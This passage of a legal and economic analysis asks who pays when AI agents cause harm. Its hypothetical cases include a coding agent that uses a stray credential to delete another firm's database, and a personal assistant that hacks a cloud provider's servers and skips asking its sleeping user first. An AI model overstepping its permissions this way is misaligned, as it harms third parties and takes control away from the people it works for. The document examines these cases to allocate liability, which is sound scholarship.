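Suppose one programming job in 100,000 ends with the agent wrongly destroying a $50,000 database, an expected loss of 50 cents per job. If approving every deletion takes $30 of a programmer's time per job, a firm that skips approval is careless only if more than about one job in 1,700 goes wrong. Restricting the agent's token to the project's own database might cost $10 once and last for 100 jobs, or 10 cents per job, so a firm that does not do it is careless. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but by this measure a firm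 has more reason to limit the agent's access than to watch it work.

IMDA's group tested the user's duty on a hypothetical case. Alice tells her personal assistant agent to ask permission before doing anything sensitive, then asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The document with her details is stored with a cloud provider whose servers are down for maintenance. The agent hacks the servers, prolonging the shutdown and exposing other customers' data. According to its written reasoning, it would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

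The group suggested judging someone like Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that she should have to watch a general-purpose assistant constantly. A court would probably expect more of the small firm, which employs programmers who know what a token can do. Alice's case also suggests that written instructions are a weak precaution. If the agent would have ignored a better-worded instruction, the lack of one did not cause the harm. Without the token, however, the agent could not have made the deletion.

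The group listed measures that businesses supplying agents could take, depending on what each controls. A deployer could test how reliably its agent follows instructions and give users ways to intervene. A developer could train the model to follow instructions, build in protections against harmful acts, and disclose known weaknesses, such as how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. Some members thought developers should have to deal only with general risks, because they cannot anticipate every use of their models. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model. The second view is stronger for coding agents, because developers train and advertise their models for programming, and deleting the wrong data is an obvious risk of that use.

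### Which harms are foreseeable?

Defendants in negligence cases are generally liable only for the kinds of harm a reasonable person would have foreseen. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) predicts that victims of AI agents will describe the risk broadly and defendants will describe it very narrowly. The outside company would say it was foreseeable that a coding agent might delete data it should not touch. The developer would say nobody could have expected this model to find a stray token and use it on this server.

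Much of the case law favours describing the harm in general terms. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted an explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, which was enough for liability. IMDA's group cited Singaporean authority for the same rule. After the PocketOS deletion in April 2026, a company supplying coding agents would find it hard to argue that lost data was an unforeseeable kind of harm.

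The rule helps less when an agent does something far removed from its task. The group considered it arguable that Alice's assistant had escalated so abnormally that the cloud provider's loss was too remote. Some members answered that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so the unpredictability is foreseeable. That argument is too broad, because it would make every harm by an agent foreseeable, including harms that no precaution could have targeted.

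Abungu, writing about personal injury, thinks that excusing a developer because the harm came about in a novel or obscure way misallocates responsibility. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, starts by contrast from the observation that AI often errs in ways humans do not, so people should not be expected to foresee its errors. Rane would base responsibility on how each party behaved given what it knew about the system's tendencies. Both approaches would probably lead to the same result for the deletion. Under either, a developer would be liable if it knew from its tests that its model sometimes used credentials it came across but told nobody.

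When someone deliberately misuses an agent, that person is the obvious defendant. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of English legal experts, concluded in July 2026 that a developer or deployer would be unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company had failed to use a power to prevent the misuse when it should have. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as adding that the more general-purpose the AI, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be".

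### Is a model a product?

Under product liability, the outside company might not have to prove that anyone was careless, but only if a product was involved. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Services do not count, and courts have generally excluded ideas too. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and fell so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product, and distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass.

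*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the same issue for a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

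This reasoning fits a coding agent better than a chatbot, because a delete command takes effect without first conveying ideas to a reader. The deployer's software looks much like a product, since the firm installs it on its own computers. The developer can more plausibly claim to provide a service, because the firm never possesses the model and pays for each use.

Under the *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and its absence made the product unreasonably unsafe. The outside company could easily propose an alternative in which the deployer's program asks for approval only when a command uses a credential the firm did not supply for the job. Such commands would be rare enough that approvals would cost less than $30 a job. An alternative design for the model is harder to identify. A rival model that wrongly deletes half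 as many databases would be useful evidence, but the developer could answer that the rival is worse at other tasks or finishes less work.

Suppliers can also be liable for inadequate warnings. A developer usually warns the deployer, and courts often let a supplier rely on an informed business customer to pass warnings on. A warning that agents can behave unexpectedly is of little use to a deployer, but a warning that the model sometimes deletes data without checking who owns it shows the deployer that it should add an approval step. But no warning would have reached the outside company, and under the *Restatement*'s commentary, warnings are not a substitute for a reasonably safe design.

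### Components and modifications

The developer can also argue in its defence that it supplied only a component of the agent. Under section 5 of the *Restatement*, the seller of a component is liable if the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. If the component is sound, the seller is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

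The rule protected DuPont in a 1996 case about jaw implants. DuPont had supplied Teflon to Vitek, which used it in implants that broke down in patients' jaws. After Vitek went bankrupt, the patients sued DuPont. The Eighth Circuit ruled for DuPont because it had sold a material with many safe uses and had not designed the implants. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of businesses could make the same argument, even if the deployer had gone bankrupt.

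That defence weakens as the developer becomes more involved in integrating its model into the product. Judge Conway let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI. Anthropic's ready-made shell tool, and its training of models to use it, could support a similar allegation, as could sending engineers to help a deployer build its agent. An ordinary API contract with public documentation and no special help probably could not support one.

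Changes made after the sale can also shift liability. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine crushed a young worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a design that had been safe until the employer altered it. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn against such a change.

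Writing a system prompt or connecting tools to a model is hardly a modification in this sense, because developers sell API access for exactly that purpose. Retraining a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests is much closer to cutting a hole in the gate. In the deletion case, the firm itself might have modified the product. If the deployer's program asked for confirmation before every unusual deletion and an impatient programmer at the firm had switched off that check, the deployer would have a strong defence, although *Liriano* suggests that the deployer should have warned her first.

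### Decisions about chatbots and agents

An article in Solicitors Journal found no court case that directly addresses AI agents. The closest decisions mostly concern systems that made statements or sorted people, and they made different parties answerable.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held an airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by a chatbot it had deployed. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest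 and fees. Nobody sued the chatbot's developer, and the decision does not bind other courts.

A German court went further with Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams after confusing them with unrelated companies. In a ruling dated 28 May 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It held Google responsible for the results without proof of fault because only Google could influence the algorithms. It also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links.

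The publishers won an interim injunction but no damages. Google said the ruling was not final, and So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reported that the company was set to appeal. Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges thought that users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, nevertheless sees German courts converging on liability, citing decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter on appeal from Hamm. Google was both developer and deployer in the Munich case, so the ruling does not show how to divide a loss between the two.

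*Mobley v. Workday* concerns hiring software rather than a chatbot or an AI agent that can delete databases, but it comes closer to dividing responsibility between a supplier and its customers. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, once within an hour and in the middle of the night. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday itself could be liable under federal discrimination law as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025, she let Mobley proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The theory depends on statutes that cover an employer's agents, and tort law has no equivalent for outside companies.

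*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the only one of these decisions about an AI agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's store, and sued under the federal hacking law when Perplexity did not.

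A trial judge granted Amazon an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit overturned it on August 4. The appeals judges reasoned that the law punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that the user was the one accessing Amazon because Perplexity's assistant is a tool, not a person. They limited the ruling to Perplexity's technical design and left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does (McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

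The Ninth Circuit let its decision stand on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, arguing that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon directly, contrary to what Perplexity had told the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If so, the main reason for the ruling would no longer hold.

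By this reasoning, it was the small firm that entered the outside company's server in the deletion incident. This does not show whether the firm, the deployer or the developer was careless.

### England, Singapore and the European Union

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK taskforce, concludes that existing English law can handle AI harms. Whittaker, who sat on the taskforce's expert group, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that the taskforce expects careless users and the developers of narrow applications to be liable for foreseeable harm. It thinks developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

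The taskforce also thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The two conclusions mostly concern different facts, so they largely do not conflict. Model developers foresee that their models will be used for programming and test them extensively for it, so the developer in the deletion case could not defend itself by arguing that its model is general-purpose. It would have to show that it had taken reasonable care.

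The taskforce stated categorically that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI's failures, because AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI. If English judges agree, they could not use *Viasystems* to treat the firm and the deployer as the coding agent's joint employers, and the outside company would have to prove negligence. Strict product liability would not help the company, because English law currently limits it to tangible goods. The Law Commission plans to review that limit.

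Most of IMDA's group agreed that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, but the group was more worried than the taskforce about proof. Some members thought a victim might never discover what had gone wrong inside a model. The group therefore discussed a strict regime in which the developer, the deployer and others would be liable to the victim from the start and settle their shares afterwards. Critics objected that a careful company would owe as much as a careless one. One proposed compromise was to restrict the regime to high-risk uses or cap damages. Singapore has not adopted any of these proposals.

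The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software accessed through the cloud, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, with the help of some presumptions, but they do not have to prove fault.

The deployer that sells the coding agent under its own name would be a manufacturer under the directive. The developer could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, but not if the defect came from the design of the finished agent. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service also becomes a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who releases an open model is not liable under it, though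 a company that sells an agent built on that model can be.

None of this would help the outside company. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it covers lost data only if the data was not used for professional purposes. If the agent had deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. A business that lost its customer database would have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

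### Dividing the $50,000

When several parties are liable, an American jury normally assigns each a percentage of responsibility. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) recommends basing the percentages on how risky each party's conduct was, how aware the party was of the risk, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. Juries can compare carelessness with strict liability. In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart* (1978), a shopping cart had fallen on a customer's foot. The jury assigned 80 percent of the responsibility to the supermarket, which was both negligent and strictly liable, and 20 percent to the cart's manufacturer, which was only strictly liable. The California Supreme Court allowed them to split the damages in those proportions.

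Most American states reduce the damages if the victim was also careless, and many reject the claim entirely if the victim was more to blame than the defendants. A few, including Virginia and Maryland, still reject it if the victim was careless at all. English courts can reduce the damages because of the victim's carelessness but cannot refuse them entirely for that reason.

Suppose the small firm left a token for the outside company's server in a file the agent could read, the deployer's program ran deletions without asking anyone, and the outside company kept no backups. The developer had tested its model for destructive commands and warned deployers that the model sometimes issued them, and the requests did not show who owned the database. If the court accepts that the data was property, the firm and the deployer should both be liable for negligence. The deployer may also be liable for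 a defective design. The developer should not be liable, because it took reasonable care and supplied a sound component.

A fair division would be 50 percent to the firm ($25,000), 40 percent to the deployer ($20,000) and 10 percent to the outside company ($5,000). The firm's share is largest because it was the only defendant that could have known whose server the token opened. Another jury might reverse the firm's and deployer's shares, reasoning that the deployer's missing approval step endangered strangers on every customer's jobs.

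The firm has only $5,000, so the amount the outside company collects depends on what the state does about the missing $20,000.

| Rule | Firm pays | Deployer pays | Outside company collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes only its own share, as in Florida | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| The court spreads the missing money over the remaining parties, including the victim | $5,000 | $36,000 | $41,000 |
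| Joint and several liability, as in California for financial losses | $5,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 |

Texas makes a defendant jointly liable only if it bears more than half of the responsibility. The firm bears exactly 50 percent, so it would not be jointly liable, and the result would match Florida's.

These rules also give the outside company a reason to sue the developer even when its case is weak. Suppose the jury had assigned the developer 5 percent and the deployer 35 percent, and the deployer had then gone bankrupt with nothing left to pay. The developer would owe $2,500 in Florida but $40,000 in California. In California it would have a right to recover the amount above its share from the firm and the deployer, but it would collect almost nothing.

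## How does each allocation change how far developers restrict use and how carefully users supervise?

The developer and the small firm decide how careful to be long before the database is lost, with some idea of how a court would divide the $50,000. Economists judge a liability rule largely by its effect on those decisions.

### Care and activity

*Liability for Accidents* (2005), by the economist Steven Shavell, models a person who spends x on precautions and causes harm h with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best amount of care minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the person pays for both and so chooses the best amount. Under negligence, a person who takes the care that courts require owes nothing. If courts require the best amount, it is also the person's cheapest choice, because anyone who spends less has to pay for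 the harm.

Strict liability and negligence differ in how they affect the amount of an activity people do. Even a careful driver occasionally injures someone. Strict liability makes him pay for those accidents, so he has a reason to drive less. Negligence does not, so he drives more than he would if he bore the full cost. The same applies to how much firms use agents, which ranges from a few times a week to all day.

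### When both the developer and the user can prevent harm

This example covers one developer and all its customers over a year, with invented figures in millions of dollars. For simplicity, each user is also its own deployer. If nobody takes precautions, the agents do 5.0 of harm to outsiders. Developer safeguards cost 1.0 and, on their own, reduce the harm to 2.0. User checks cost 0.8 and, on their own, reduce it to 3.0. With both, the harm is 0.9. The total cost, precautions plus harm, is therefore 5.0 with neither, 3.0 with safeguards alone, 3.8 with checks alone and 2.7 with both.

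If users alone are strictly liable, the developer pays for none of the harm, so it does not spend the 1.0 on restricting use. Users can skip checking and bear 5.0 in harm, or spend 0.8 on checking and bear 3.0. They check because it costs them less, and the total cost is 3.8.

If the developer alone is strictly liable, users have no reason to spend 0.8 on preventing harm that the developer pays for. The developer adds safeguards because spending 1.0 on them reduces the harm it pays for from 5.0 to 2.0, for a total cost of 3.0.

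If the developer is strictly liable but can recover the loss from users who skipped their checks, skipping would cost users 2.0 when the developer has safeguards and 5.0 when it does not. Checking costs only 0.8, so users check either way, and the developer can't expect to recover anything. It would bear 3.0 without safeguards and 1.9 with them, including the cost of the safeguards, so it adds them. The total cost to both parties is 2.7. Shavell reaches a similar result for accidents that an injurer and a victim can both prevent, where a careless victim loses the claim.

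Negligence liability for both developers and users also leads to 2.7, if courts can tell who took care. When the developer has safeguards, users who skip their checks are the only careless party and owe 2.0. When users check, a developer without safeguards owes 3.0. Taking care is cheaper for each of them, so both do it, and the victims bear the remaining 0.9 because nobody was careless.

Who pays for that $0.9 million of harm also affects how much people use agents. If a million jobs share these costs equally, each job requires $1.80 of precautions and causes 90 cents of harm on average. Under negligence, a user goes ahead with a job worth $2.00, although it costs $2.70 once the harm to outsiders is included. If the developer is strictly liable, its price includes the 90 cents and the user drops the job.

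Splitting the loss in fixed shares works less well. If the developer and users each bear half of it regardless of how careful they were, users skip the checks when the developer has safeguards. The checks would prevent another 1.1 of harm, but users would save only 0.55 of that and would have to spend 0.8. The total is then 3.0. No fixed split makes both precautions worthwhile, because users would need to bear at least 73 percent of the loss to check and the developer at least 48 percent to add safeguards. Shavell argues more generally that sharing strict liability among several injurers weakens each one's incentive, whereas under negligence a careless injurer faces the whole loss if the others are careful. American juries adjust the shares to fit each party's conduct, which is closer to negligence than to a fixed split.

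Many writers ask instead who could prevent the harm most cheaply, the "least cost avoider". Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, thinks this is generally the developer, which chooses the training data, design and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, agrees, because users usually lack expertise and control. Developer safeguards are the better single precaution in the example, but Shavell points out that the least cost avoider approach assumes one party's care is enough to prevent the accident. When each party catches mistakes the other misses, as in the example, relying on only one of them wastes 0.3. Herbosch partly allows for this, since he would also hold users responsible when they understand the risk, as when a doctor knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it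 anyway.

The results also depend on how much safeguards cost. A filter that blocks thousands of legitimate commands to stop a few bad ones costs much more than the computing needed to run it. If safeguards cost 2.2 instead of 1.0, the total cost is lowest, at 3.8, when users check and the developer adds no safeguards. If the developer alone were strictly liable, it would still add them, and the total would be 4.2.

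### Users who cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a possible liability of $100,000. For that person, being held liable for $100,000 is no worse than losing $30,000.

Suppose users alone are strictly liable but can cover only 20 percent of any loss. Skipping the checks costs them 1.0, a fifth of the 5.0 loss. Checking costs them 1.4, which is 0.8 for the checks plus a fifth of the remaining 3.0 loss. Nobody checks, so the total cost is 5.0, and victims bear 4.0 of it. Checking saves users money only if they can cover more than 40 percent of a loss. In the model from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), deployers also check less as their share of the harm falls, and they stop as it approaches zero.

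Negligence makes the problem milder, as Shavell showed in 1986. Users who check owe nothing. Checking costs them 0.8 and skipping it costs 1.0, so they check. But if the developer adds safeguards, the harm falls to 2.0 and skipping the checks costs users only 0.4, so they stop checking.

| Rule | Total cost if users can pay in full | Total cost if users can pay 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Users alone, strict liability | 3.8 | 5.0 |
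| Users alone, negligence | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Developer alone, strict liability | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Developer strictly liable, recovering from users who skipped checks | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Both, strict liability in equal shares | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Both, negligence with joint and several liability | 2.7 | 3.0 |

Users' poverty raises the total by 0.3 when the developer is strictly liable and can recover from careless users, and by 1.2 when users alone are strictly liable. This difference is the best economic argument for making developers liable, and it does not depend on developers being more to blame.

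Joint and several liability can have the same effect. Suppose both parties are strictly liable, and the court assigns 10 percent of the loss to the developer and 90 percent to the users, who can pay only 20 percent of the loss. If each party owes only its own share, safeguards would raise the developer's cost from 0.5 to 1.2, so it doesn't add them. Users don't check either, and the total cost is 5.0. Under joint and several liability, the developer also has to cover what the users cannot pay. Safeguards would then lower its cost from 4.0 to 2.6, so it adds them and the total cost falls to 3.0.

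The company with the money could realistically end up with a low share of the liability. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, the jurors shifted some of the blame for what an AI system did to its user, who usually has less money than the deployer. The paper therefore recommends joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, even if this slows deployment. The experiment suggests that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to reach a rich defendant, which is a common worry about such a rule. This finding may not apply to model developers, because the experiment dealt with deployers, and developers are further from the accident and often richer.

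### When contracts undo the legal rule

A contract between the developer and its users can produce the same precautions whichever of them the law makes liable. Suppose users alone are strictly liable and can pay in full. Without safeguards, they check and bear total costs of 3.8. Safeguards would reduce those costs to 1.7, so users would pay up to 2.1 for them, while providing them costs the developer 1.0. At a fee of 1.5, both sides gain, and their combined costs fall to 2.7. If the developer alone is liable, it can offer a discount of 0.9 to users who check, which is more than the 0.8 that checking costs them and less than the 1.1 that it saves the developer.

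*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies bargaining of this kind between one model provider and several competing businesses that use its model. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each business then negotiates a fee, chooses its own spending on safety, and decides how much to produce. Tsoy finds that the provider can profit from safety even if accidents cost it nothing, because a safer model earns higher fees. The provider may still spend too little, because the fees don't capture the full value of a safer model. Making the provider liable changes little, because the provider adds the expected cost of accidents to its fee.

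Tsoy's model covers only accidents that harm the businesses themselves, through lost reputation or penalties. If an agent's victims are outsiders and the user cannot fully compensate them, bargaining does not help. Users who can pay only 20 percent of the damages bear losses of 1.0 without safeguards and 0.4 with them. They would pay at most 0.6 for safeguards that cost 1.0, so the developer does not add them. The outside company that lost its database would have contributed, but it did not know it was at risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that contracts divide losses between deployer and provider but do nothing for the person harmed.

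Bargaining also fails when users cannot tell how risky each product is. Shavell finds that if buyers know the risk of each firm's product, firms compete on safety and liability is unnecessary. If buyers know only the average risk, no firm can charge more for a safer product, so without liability no firm spends anything on safety. A small business choosing a coding agent is usually in the second position. It can read a developer's published test results, but it cannot tell how often the model would delete the wrong database in its own projects.

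Most users never negotiate liability terms. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball writes that developers have long offered software "as-is" and disclaimed all liability in contracts that customers have little power to change. Ball would still rely more on contracts. He imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each commercial use, with generous cover for a florist, less for a hospital, and provisions to compensate outsiders. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims. A reader objected that the hard cases involve a careless developer and an injured stranger with no contract between them. Under Ball's proposal, that stranger would depend on terms written by two other parties.

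Existing contracts shift liability both to providers and to customers. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to cover customers against some claims about its generative AI, which *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites as an early example of indemnity in AI purchasing. Ball notes that cloud companies routinely indemnify customers for low-risk uses of their services. By contrast, OpenAI's terms for its Dots agents make the customer responsible for the agents' transactions.

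If users promise to cover all of a strictly liable developer's losses, the promise can undo the law's effect. When users can pay in full, the developer no longer gains from safeguards, and the total rises from 3.0 to 3.8 unless users bargain for safeguards. When users can cover only 20 percent, the developer still bears most of the loss and keeps its safeguards. These indemnities, which some lawmakers want to void, therefore weaken a developer's care most when users can pay in full.

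A cap on liability works in a similar way. Suppose the deployer has paid the outside company $40,000 and has a good claim against the developer for half. If the deployer's contract with the developer limits claims to the $12,000 in fees the deployer paid that year, the deployer recovers $12,000 instead of $20,000. Like an indemnity, the cap doesn't affect the outside company's own claim.

### What insurers exclude and what they price

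Insurance could cover damages that a small firm can't pay, but the firm has little reason to buy it. A firm with $5,000 that buys $50,000 of liability insurance spends nine-tenths of its premium on losses it would never have paid. Shavell's 1986 model predicts that even people who dislike risk buy no insurance if their wealth is below a certain level.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI risk with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies on January 1, 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for several types of policy, including those covering professional mistakes. Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover, the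 Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million linked to an audit, and HSB has sold a policy for small businesses since March.

Insurers had some public position on 461 combinations. They claimed to cover 53 percent of these, were unclear on about 27 percent and excluded about 20 percent. These figures describe what insurers advertise, and Leung and colleagues warn that the actual policies would show less cover. The small firm might find that its general policy excludes the deletion and that its cyber policy was not written with an AI agent in mind.

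Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, call this unclear cover "silent" and argue that most insurers now carry AI risks they have not priced. Trout works for AIUC, which has a commercial interest in that argument. More importantly, three companies supply the models for over 80 percent of deployments, according to the report. Insurers rely on accidents being mostly independent, so that many premiums pay for a few claims, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider, at least for now.

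If insurers follow this advice, deployers could insure against their own mistakes but not against flaws in the model. A rule that made them pay for those flaws would then burden them with losses they could neither prevent nor insure against. The developer can do more to prevent such losses, though it might also struggle to find an insurer for claims on that scale.

Insurance can make policyholders more or less careful. Shavell explains that an insurer that can observe precautions will charge less for good ones, while an insurer that cannot observe them protects careless customers from the consequences. An insurer can easily check whether a deployer's program asks for approval before deletions, but not whether anyone reads the request before clicking "yes". Li adds that past losses are a poor guide to price because agents do not behave the same way each time. Trout and colleagues would instead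 have insurers rely on tests of the agent and work with model developers to track how policyholders use AI. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can have more influence over an activity when the law imposes more liability for it. Insurers would have little reason to press developers about accidents for which only users are liable.

### Refusals, identity checks, price and open weights

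Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) uses "gatekeeper liability" to mean liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Governments and courts have applied the idea to accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A developer that supplies its model through an API could also act as a gatekeeper, because it can refuse a request or a customer.

Gatekeeper liability works best when the gatekeeper can recognize the wrong and the wrongdoer cannot easily go elsewhere. A developer may be able to recognize the wrong in a request to break into a named company's server, but not in a delete command during ordinary programming. The second condition is even less likely to hold, because a rejected customer can try a rival or download a model. Developers also earn money from the customers they would have to turn away. Shavell warns in his survey that extending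 liability to more parties adds legal costs. In his example, a homeowner would have to pay for an accident caused by a delivery truck on its way to the house, and the extra caution would be too small to justify the lawsuits.

How often a developer refuses requests depends on whether it can charge for risk. Suppose a task is worth $30 to the user, earns the developer 50 cents, and has one chance in 5,000 of causing a $50,000 loss, or $10 on average. The task is worth doing, and a user who is strictly liable and can pay would go ahead. A strictly liable developer that charges the same price for every request would refuse it, since it expects to lose $9.50. If it could add a $10 charge, it would accept. Under negligence, it needs to refuse only requests that a court would consider careless to accept, but Shavell shows that people tend to take too much care when they cannot predict how courts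 will judge them. A developer facing that uncertainty would probably refuse too many requests, at least until courts had decided some cases.

Identity checks matter most if the developer can recover its losses from careless users, because it has to find those users and they have to be able to pay. In the example, the developer would want customers who could cover at least 40 percent of a loss, and might ask for a deposit or proof of insurance. If users alone are liable, the developer loses nothing by serving anonymous customers.

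Staged access means releasing a new ability to a few customers before everyone else. A strictly liable developer has a good reason to do this, because it learns the accident rate while the damages it owes are still small. Under negligence, a staged release is useful evidence that the developer took care. If only users are liable, the developer gains from staging a release only if customers value the caution.

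Prices would change too. If the costs are spread equally across the million jobs and users can pay in full, each job's costs are divided as follows.

| Rule | Added to the developer's price | Users' own costs | Borne by victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users alone, strict liability | $0 | $3.80 | $0 |
| Developer alone, strict liability | $3.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer strictly liable, recovering from users who skipped checks | $1.90 | $0.80 | $0 |
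| Both, negligence | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.90 |

The model with the lowest price therefore costs users the most overall, because they pay for accidents separately. Tsoy's analysis implies that higher token fees lead businesses to use a model less, while a higher flat subscription does not affect how much they use it once they have paid. A developer that covers its liability through subscriptions would therefore do little to discourage heavy use.

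A developer cannot recover liability costs from free users by raising prices. Under strict developer liability, a free user who ran 100 jobs a year would cost the developer an extra $300, so it would probably stop offering free agents or limit them to tasks that rarely harm outsiders, such as reading and summarizing. If only users are liable, free agents remain, but many of their users could not pay for an accident and would have little reason to check the agents' work.

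Open weights are the hardest case, because the developer can use none of these measures after release. Strict liability for whatever people do with the model would make the developer responsible for a potentially unlimited number of jobs that earn it nothing, and most developers would stop releasing capable models. A negligence rule would require sensible testing before release, and perhaps holding back models with dangerous abilities, but developers could still release the rest. If only users were liable, developers would keep releasing models, and victims would bear the losses that users couldn't pay. Even strict liability might not prevent much harm, because users could download a model from a developer in a country where victims have no realistic way to sue.

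These predictions assume that the model stays the same, but developers may redesign it in response to the rule. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) describes a game between an AI company and a doctor. The company's tool works less well for disadvantaged patients, and the doctor is liable if relying on it leads to the wrong treatment for them. As liability increases, the doctor can go from overusing the tool to underusing it and then back to overusing it, depending on how much the company changes the design in response. The rule can also leave the patients it was meant to protect with less access to AI. This is a theoretical result about medicine, but it is a good reason not to assume that more liability always leads to more caution.

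### Innovation and small deployers

Ball points out that many successful technologies, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and most software, developed with little exposure to lawsuits. He fears that tort liability could halt the growth of American software, although he doubts that AI developers should keep their protection indefinitely. Herbosch worries most that liability will delay early AI products, because much of their benefit, such as fewer accidents once self-driving cars have improved, comes later and goes to other people. Tsoy finds that strict safety standards could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

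In the example, if users can pay in full, replacing the best rule with one that exempts the developer raises the total cost from $2.7 million to $3.8 million a year, so the exemption is worthwhile only if it brings the public more than $1.1 million a year in extra benefits. If users can cover only 20 percent, the total rises from $3.0 million to $5.0 million, and the benefits would have to exceed $2 million. Uncertainty about who pays can also slow adoption. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors, and over 90 percent wanted insurance designed for AI.

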